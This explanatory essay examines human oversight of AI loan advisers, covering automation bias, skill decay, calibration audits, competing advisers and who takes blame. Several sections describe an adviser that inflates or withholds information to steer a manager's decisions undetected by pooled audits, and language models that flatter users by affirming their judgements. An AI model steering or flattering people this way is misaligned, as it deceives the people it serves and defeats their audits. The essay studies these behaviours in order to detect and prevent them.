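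The bank can look for pressure by recording when overrides happen. If it assigns files at random through the day, the adviser should be wrong about as often at five o'clock as at nine, so a fall in overrides during the day suggests tiredness or pressure. Another sign is a manager whose first judgement often differs from the adviser's, but who then adopts its answer and cannot say what changed his mind.

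### Practice without the adviser

A manager who starts with good judgement may lose it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs, such as critical thinking, alertness and knowledge of the work. They build on an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared to take over when it fails. Their paper is mainly about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, and they draw on existing research rather than new data.

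They also worry about a feedback loop. If a developer trains a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is a version of the approval objective discussed earlier, except that using the system makes its raters easier to please.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because users of a search engine evaluate results, while users of an agent have to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This argument is weaker for the loan manager, because a score for one applicant is more like a search result than a long plan.

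The closest evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan report a study of several medical centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without the AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed too. Gan and Gan also cite a simulator study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

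An organisation may let its staff's skills decline even if it cares about every mistake. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation has an automated checker and decides how much practice to pay for. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation buys less practice. In their simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent just after it fails. With an excellent checker, the organisation detects 99.3 per cent while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent just after it fails. These cases are invented, and the better checker still lowers the organisation's expected costs. But they illustrate why a manager's good results with the adviser don't show that he could manage without it.

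Retraining the decision-maker after the adviser fails may be too late. Suppose his skill declines by 10 per cent a month without practice, and new training first helps four months after the failure. To remain good enough until then, he has to start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill he needs.

Some regulators therefore require practice. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator has to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep his active status. If he falls short, he has to complete 40 hours under supervision before he resumes. An airline pilot needs at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A bank could require each manager to decide a minimum number of files without a score. The files whose scores it withholds at random to measure the adviser's influence would also provide this practice.

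The bank then has to test whether the practice works. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among files that are otherwise correct, and counting false alarms as well as missed errors, because a manager who objects to everything would catch every error. They combine the two into a standard measure of sensitivity,

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of good files wrongly challenged),

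where *z* converts a share into its position on the normal bell curve. One manager catches 50 per cent of the errors and challenges 5 per cent of the good files. Another catches 79 per cent and challenges 20 per cent. Both have a *d*′ of about 1.6, so the second manager is more suspicious than the first but no better at telling good files from bad ones. With 100 files of each kind, the standard error is about 0.25, so a single test will show large differences in skill but not a small decline from one month to the next.

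Repeating the test with the adviser switched on, and with some wrong recommendations, shows whether a manager has lost the skill or is deferring to the adviser. If he catches the errors alone but misses them when he sees a reassuring score, he still has the skill but isn't using it. More practice may not help him much, so the bank should look at his workload, his incentives and how it presents the score.

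### A checklist, strongest evidence first

1. **Give managers enough time to read the files they sign.** This rests on arithmetic, so it needs no experiment. Limit the number of files per day, or openly automate some of the decisions. Time alone will not prevent automation bias.

2. **Do not rely on managers to notice that the adviser is failing.** Experiments with radiologists and other physicians show people following wrong advice in their own field. Test the adviser separately.

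3. **Make the reasons for a recommendation quick to check against the original documents.** Five studies support this condition. Explanations that managers cannot easily check may do nothing or make matters worse.

4. **Remove penalties and targets that discourage disagreement.** The evidence from Kentucky suggests that such pressures influence decisions, but it comes from judges and does not isolate blame from other causes.

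5. **Have managers decide some files without the adviser, and test them regularly.** Observational studies of doctors and pilots support this, along with long-standing rules in aviation and nuclear power. They do not show how much practice a loan manager needs.

6. **Record a first judgement before showing the score.** The experiments conflict on whether this improves decisions. The record is useful anyway for measuring the adviser's influence.

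7. **Train managers on examples of the adviser's mistakes.** One method has worked on a task unlike lending, and general training has not prevented automation bias.

8. **Show how uncertain the adviser is, if tests confirm that the figures are calibrated.** There is little direct evidence that this helps people reject wrong advice, so it should not replace any of the other measures.

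## Auditing the adviser and the organisation that uses it

A loan manager with enough time, practice and freedom to disagree still sees one file at a time. If the adviser gives an applicant a 94 per cent chance of repaying and she defaults, the manager cannot tell whether the score was wrong or she was one of the 6 in 100 expected to default. An auditor with hundreds of results can check whether the scores are accurate overall, without relying on any manager to notice a problem.

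### Comparing scores with repayments

Suppose one manager approved 400 applicants whom the adviser had scored at a 0.94 chance of repaying. About 376 should repay, and luck would rarely change that number by more than 10. If only 320 repay, the scores were too high and the real chance was about 0.80. These figures come from Xu and Dean's example of an adviser that inflates its scores to offset a manager's caution, so this audit would expose that kind of steering.

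The auditor has to check each manager separately, because distortions for different people can cancel out. Suppose the first manager acts on the square root of the reported odds, as before, and a second is too generous and acts on 3.5 times the reported odds. To steer their decisions, the adviser reports 0.80 to the first manager when the true chance of repayment is 0.67, and 0.80 to the second when it is 0.93. If each approves 400 such applicants, about 267 of the first manager's borrowers repay and about 373 of the second's. Together that makes 640 out of 800, exactly the 80 per cent that the adviser reported, so an auditor who pooled the loans would find nothing wrong.

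The same applies to groups of applicants. In Xu and Dean's other example, the adviser reports 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man to offset a judge's leniency towards women. If these are chances of appearing in court, an auditor who looks at women and men separately will find that 40 per cent of each group appear, rather than the reported 27 and 64 per cent.

Small distortions are much harder to find. If the adviser reports 0.80 and the truth is 0.75, the auditor needs about 530 loans for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With ten managers and six groups of applicants, there are 60 comparisons, and about three will raise a false alarm even if the adviser reports every score honestly. It makes sense to check each manager's loans as a whole first, then the groups that manager treats differently, and to repeat any comparison that raises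 an alarm on new loans.

Scores can also fail this audit without any steering. After a recession, an adviser that learned from better years will overestimate everyone's chances. Steering particular managers should instead produce differences between managers. An auditor can test for this quickly, without repayment data, by submitting the same closed file through several managers' accounts and checking whether the score changes. It should not, because an applicant's chance of repaying doesn't depend on who reads her file. The test misses an adviser that exaggerates to every manager equally, so it cannot replace the comparison with repayments.

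### The missing results of refused applicants

Repayment records cover only people who got a loan. If the adviser reports 0.30 for an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.80, the manager refuses her and nobody learns that the score was wrong. An adviser could keep a whole neighbourhood from borrowing this way and still pass an audit based on those records.

The gap can also hide exaggerated scores. Suppose the adviser again reports 0.94 for 400 applicants whose true chance is 0.80, but the manager uses his knowledge of local employers to refuse 60 of the 80 who would default. He approves 340 people, and 320 of them, or 94 per cent, repay. The scores look calibrated because he refused most of the applicants who would have defaulted.

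The random loans suggested earlier would help to close the gap. If the bank lends to 1 in 50 of the 5,000 people it would otherwise refuse each year, it gets 100 extra results, each representing 50 of those applicants. It will lose money on some of these loans, but it can keep them small. A court cannot release people at random, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, an auditor can learn something from the most lenient judges, who release many people their colleagues would have detained.

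### Comparing the report with what the adviser knew

Even complete results would not expose every kind of steering. The broker described earlier used a flag that was calibrated, like the prosecutor's evidence, yet he got the approvals he wanted by leaving 80 of 180 future defaulters unflagged among the good applicants.

The auditor therefore needs the software to store its best estimate for every applicant before that estimate is converted into a flag, label or displayed score. The auditor can then work out how many decisions would have changed if the manager had seen the estimates. If the broker's software could identify all 180 future defaulters but left 80 of them unflagged, the manager would have refused those 80 after seeing its estimates.

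A report can differ from the estimate for innocent reasons. In the fact-checking experiment, three rough levels served people as well as exact estimates did. It helps to look at who gains from the changed decisions. All 80 approvals earned the broker a commission. If a bank had only rounded its scores to make them easier to read, the changed decisions would probably have included both approvals and refusals.

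Stored estimates don't help an auditor catch a designer who avoids finding things out. The prosecutor who orders a weak test has nothing to hide afterwards, because he never learned who was innocent. In such cases, the auditor can train a second model for accuracy alone, on all the data the vendor could have used. If this model separates good and bad borrowers much better than the vendor's, the vendor should explain why. A language model may also write its advice without ever producing a separate estimate. The auditor could prompt the same model for a probability alone, in a new session that mentions neither the manager nor any sponsor, but the answer only approximates the estimate it would have given in the original session.

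### Limiting what the adviser learns about the manager

To steer a particular manager precisely, a designer has to know how he responds to scores, and records of honest advice may be enough to work this out. The bank should therefore limit who can see these records. Limiting the amount of data would not help much, because a manager who signs hundreds of files a month soon produces plenty. The vendor needs applicants' files and repayments to make its predictions accurate, but it doesn't need the manager's name or his decisions. Because only approved applicants have repayment records, those records reveal some of his decisions, so the bank should also remove anything that links a loan to a manager or a branch.

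The bank's auditors do need the names, because they have to check each manager's scores separately. The data should therefore be held only by people who don't design or tune the adviser.

These limits do not prevent steering that relies on habits most people share. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, a formula for exaggerating advice, developed using data from Americans, also worked on British participants. A designer who knows that people generally discount high probabilities can exaggerate those probabilities for everyone without any data about this bank's staff.

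The limits also have a drawback, because the adviser could use the same data to correct honest mistakes. If the adviser is not allowed to learn that a manager exaggerates small risks, the manager will keep doing so and will refuse loans to some good customers.

The bank can recover part of this loss by giving him the information instead. Its auditors could tell him that when the adviser reports 80 per cent, he lends as if it had reported 67. If this is an honest mistake, he has a reason to change. If he replies that he minds defaults more than the bank does, the bank has found a disagreement that a secret correction would have overridden. But the bank could not just announce the exaggerated scores, because once he knows that 94 means 80, he may read it as 80 and again lend as if it were 67. An open correction has to change how he reads scores, which takes training and may not fully succeed.

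### When a second adviser helps

A second adviser may tell a manager what the first one left out, but *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that competition between advisers can also reduce the information they reveal. Courts with opposing lawyers rest partly on the idea that competition brings out more information.

In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for any given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients buy whichever drug seems more likely to work for them. The other half buy a drug only if that chance is above 0.5. Each company can either reveal which patients its drug works for or reveal nothing. If neither reveals anything, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If only one does, its own sales fall to 20 per cent and its rival's rise to 40, because many patients who learn that its drug won't work for them buy the other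 one. Each company therefore sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. If both revealed the information, each would sell to 34 per cent, so two colluding companies would choose to reveal it, and competition leaves patients less informed than collusion would.

The result changes if each company can also reveal the facts about its rival's drug. Each then gains by exposing the other, and patients can learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition never produces less information than collusion, whatever the advisers want, if each adviser alone can add any information that all of them together could add. If some adviser cannot, competition can produce less information than collusion, depending on what the advisers want. A bank that adds a second adviser should therefore give it the whole file and let it comment on the first adviser's recommendation.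 Two brokers' chatbots that can each discuss only their own loans are in a similar position to the drug companies that stayed silent.

The theorem assumes that providing information takes no money or effort, that everyone sees the information and that the advisers choose at the same time. It also assumes that no adviser can bury the others' information under useless messages, which is doubtful for chatbots that write long replies instantly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing verifiable facts takes money or effort, extra advisers can leave a person worse off, because each has less reason to disclose when the others do. If advisers speak in turn, each may also keep quiet for fear of what the others would reveal in reply. More encouragingly, in an experiment by Wu and Ye, also titled *Competition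 in Persuasion*, two competing advisers who spoke in turn revealed more in total than a single adviser did.

### Advisers with different bad motives

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask whether several advisers with the wrong aims can serve a person as well as one with the right aims. They imagine a doctor who consults several medical chatbots, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every sponsor wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. Since each drug has only one manufacturer, these biases cancel out on average.

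Their condition makes this precise. Let *u* be the doctor's utility and *U*ᵢ the utility of adviser *i*, both of which depend on her action *a* and the state of the world *y*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that for every action and state

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*.

If a single adviser who shared her aims could lead her to the best decision, then in any equilibrium between the biased advisers she loses at most 2*ε* compared with having that adviser. Suppose she lost more. Whichever biased adviser switched to telling her everything useful, she would then make the best decision and gain more than 2*ε*. The weighted average of the advisers' utilities stays within *ε* of hers, so it would rise too. At least one adviser could therefore gain by switching, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

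The condition fails when all the advisers are biased in the same direction. Suppose three drug companies each add 0.3 to their adviser's utility when the doctor prescribes their drug. With equal weights, every drug adds 0.1 to the average, so the biases cancel out when she is choosing between drugs. But prescribing nothing adds nothing, so the average is biased against it even when the patient needs no drug. The smallest possible *ε* is then 0.05, and she could lose up to 0.1. Including an adviser from a health insurer that adds 0.3 for prescribing nothing would restore the balance. A buyer should therefore check whether there is an outcome that every adviser's owner wants. For the loan manager, that might be the customer taking out a loan.

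A similar guarantee holds if the doctor tries all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best, and it needs fewer assumptions about what an ideal adviser could tell her. This is closer to how a bank buys software, since the bank could test several vendors' advisers on its own closed files before signing a contract. But the guarantee assumes that the winner doesn't change its product afterwards, that the bank can tell which adviser serves it best, and that the vendors have settled into an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised.

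They also tested whether a mixture of misaligned models can come close to a person's aims. They gave a language model 100 variations of a prompt and compared its judgements with a target. The best weighted mixture had about half the error of the best single variation on ethical questions, and less than a third on film ratings. But they fitted the weights to known answers. A simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single variation, so a manager shouldn't expect good advice from averaging five chatbots' answers. A person with a single misaligned adviser has no competition to rely on, and *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) examines how much of that adviser's advice is still useful.

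### A personal chatbot as the second adviser

A manager can also consult a second adviser, such as a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that the first adviser incurs a loss if the manager consults the chatbot only sometimes, but this does not mean the manager gets the decisions he wants.

Suppose the manager and his chatbot both think 8 per cent is the right interest rate, and the bank wants him to charge 10. As before, he gives the chatbot half the weight when he consults it and splits the rest equally between his own view and the bank's recommendation. The bank's loss is greatest if he asks the chatbot two times out of three. Its best recommendation is then 13.3 per cent. He charges 9.3 when he asks and 10.7 when he doesn't, for an average of about 9.8, so the chatbot moves the average only slightly towards his own view. Customers whose files he doesn't check pay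 more than the 10 per cent they would have paid without the chatbot, because the bank exaggerates to allow for it. If he always asked, the bank would recommend 16 and get its 10 per cent every time. The model leaves out that a recommendation of 16 would probably make him suspicious.

Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment suggests that the manager may also be more predictable than he thinks. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the chatbot's advice. They saw it in 51 per cent of rounds with a four-character code and 25 per cent of rounds with a ten-character code. A small inconvenience seems to discourage people from getting a second opinion, although everyone did the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or differences between the tasks may explain part of the drop.

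Participants also differed widely in how often they obtained the chatbot's advice. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it in those rounds and 3 obtained it every time. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 never obtained it, 12 did once and 29 did both times. If everyone had been equally likely to obtain it in each round, those numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. An adviser that knows a manager's habits could therefore often predict whether he will consult the chatbot, and could offset its advice much more exactly. A second opinion protects the manager better if the first adviser has no data about when he seeks one.

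### Advisers that share data or an owner

If two advisers use the same data, they may share its mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 10 applicants in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same applicant in about 1 case in 100. If 8 of each adviser's 10 errors come from mistakes in a shared credit file that affect both in the same way, both will be wrong in at least 8 cases in 100. The manager would feel reassured when the advisers agreed, even though they were relying largely on the same evidence.

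Sharing the same data does less harm when the concern is that an adviser might withhold facts to serve its own interests. In Collina and colleagues' model, all the advisers have the same information, and competition still works because each could reveal what another withholds. A bank therefore needs a source with different records to catch errors in the data, and an adviser with different interests to catch withheld facts.

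A common owner removes the difference in interests between advisers. If one company owned all three medical chatbots and wanted its own drug prescribed, averaging their utilities would leave the bias unchanged, even if the chatbots had different brand names. A buyer should therefore ask who owns each adviser, who pays for it and which underlying model it runs on.

### Who takes the blame

When a steered decision goes wrong, the manager who made it is held responsible. Xu and Dean call this accountability laundering. The designer gets the decisions it wants, and a human who seemed free to choose answers for them. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which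 protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, took much of the blame.

Accountability laundering needs a designer who gains from the decisions, but a moral crumple zone can form without anyone intending it. The manager who has to sign 300 files a day is in a crumple zone even if nobody has manipulated the scores. Treating him as the cause of a bad decision would leave the next manager with the same workload. It is more useful to ask who could have prevented the mistake, and to keep the records that would show it.

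| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The score differed from the adviser's own estimate | The designer | Stored estimates and displayed scores |
| The manager had 96 seconds per file | The bank | Files assigned and hours worked |
| The credit file contained a false missed payment | The agency that supplied it | The source of each input |
| The manager ignored a document he had time to read | The manager | His notes and the documents he opened |

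The SCHUFA judgment shifts some responsibility to the scoring agency, because an agency whose score nearly always determines the outcome can no longer say that only its customers decide.

### Justifying a tool before anyone uses it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such rules, though meant to protect people, can make the problem worse. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he argues that the evidence is against this. By relying on that assumption, they also make faulty and controversial tools look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of a tool by pointing to the official who checks its output, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability for the harm the tool does.

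Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public must then be able to review and approve this justification before the agency adopts the tool. A court system that wanted a risk score would have to show, for example, that judges catch the score's errors in tests. Today a court system can often buy the score first, and critics then have to prove that judges miss its errors.

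One reasonable objection to Green is that the evidence against human reviewers is strong but not uniform. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did notice some faulty scores, and a rule that treated their checks as worthless would have removed a real safeguard. Green's proposal avoids this problem because an agency with such evidence could present it. A more serious problem is that institutions can rubber-stamp too. The officials who write the justification may be the ones who want the tool, and few members of the public will read a technical report on it. An approval can also go out of date when the vendor updates the software, so it should expire after any major change. Private banks have no equivalent of a public vote. A regulator could review their evidence, but only if it had the staff and skill to do so.

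Isabella Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but draws a different conclusion. She argues that its quality depends on the relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. A score that seems certain may stop a professional from asking a colleague for a second view. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did so. On this view, testing each loan manager alone would miss part of what makes oversight work. A bank could have managers discuss difficult files together and report recurring errors to the developers, who could visit the branches to see how managers use the scores. Banks offers her argument as a theory, and it still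 needs the kind of evidence that Green asks for.

### Letting the affected person object

Most of these measures concern the organisation and its staff. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it.

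The applicant can contribute facts that neither the manager nor the adviser has. She may know, for example, that the missed payment belongs to somebody with a similar name, or that she left the failing factory in March. She also has a much stronger reason than the manager to look for mistakes in her file.

Her objections help to make up for the lack of repayment data on refused applicants. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal, and a reviewer overturns 20 of those refusals. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the bank can't conclude that 40 per cent of all refusals were wrong. To find out about the others, it can randomly choose 50 refusals that nobody appealed and mix them with the appeals, without telling the reviewer which are which. If he overturns 5 of them, roughly 95 of the 950 unappealed refusals were probably mistaken, though a sample of 50 gives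 only a rough estimate. Appeals would then have caught 20 of about 115 mistakes. For a fair comparison, the reviewer would need to gather the same kind of information from both groups, which means phoning people who never appealed.

Appeals are a poor way to find mistaken approvals, because a customer who gets a loan she cannot afford has no reason to object until she misses a payment. Comparing scores with repayments is a better way to find these mistakes, so it complements appeals.

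An applicant can rarely detect steering from her own case, because she sees only her own score. Giving her both the score the manager saw and the adviser's stored estimate would help. A consumer organisation could then collect these figures from many applicants and look for differences between managers and between groups that an internal auditor might miss or prefer not to report.

Ji also sees a limit in *recourse*, which means telling people what they could change to get a better result. Recourse takes the goal for granted. An applicant who hears that she would pass with one fewer credit card learns how to meet the score's criteria, but she gets no chance to argue that the score should count her ten years of rent paid on time. A bank that takes objections seriously would send such arguments to whoever chooses the adviser's inputs, as well as to the person who reconsiders her file.

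All this puts work on the applicant, and Ji points out that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and less familiarity with institutions. If the bank corrects only the files of people who complain, it will mainly help those with the time and confidence to complain. When an appeal reveals a mistake that could affect others, such as a credit agency confusing people with similar names, the bank should check for the same mistake in the files of everyone it refused.
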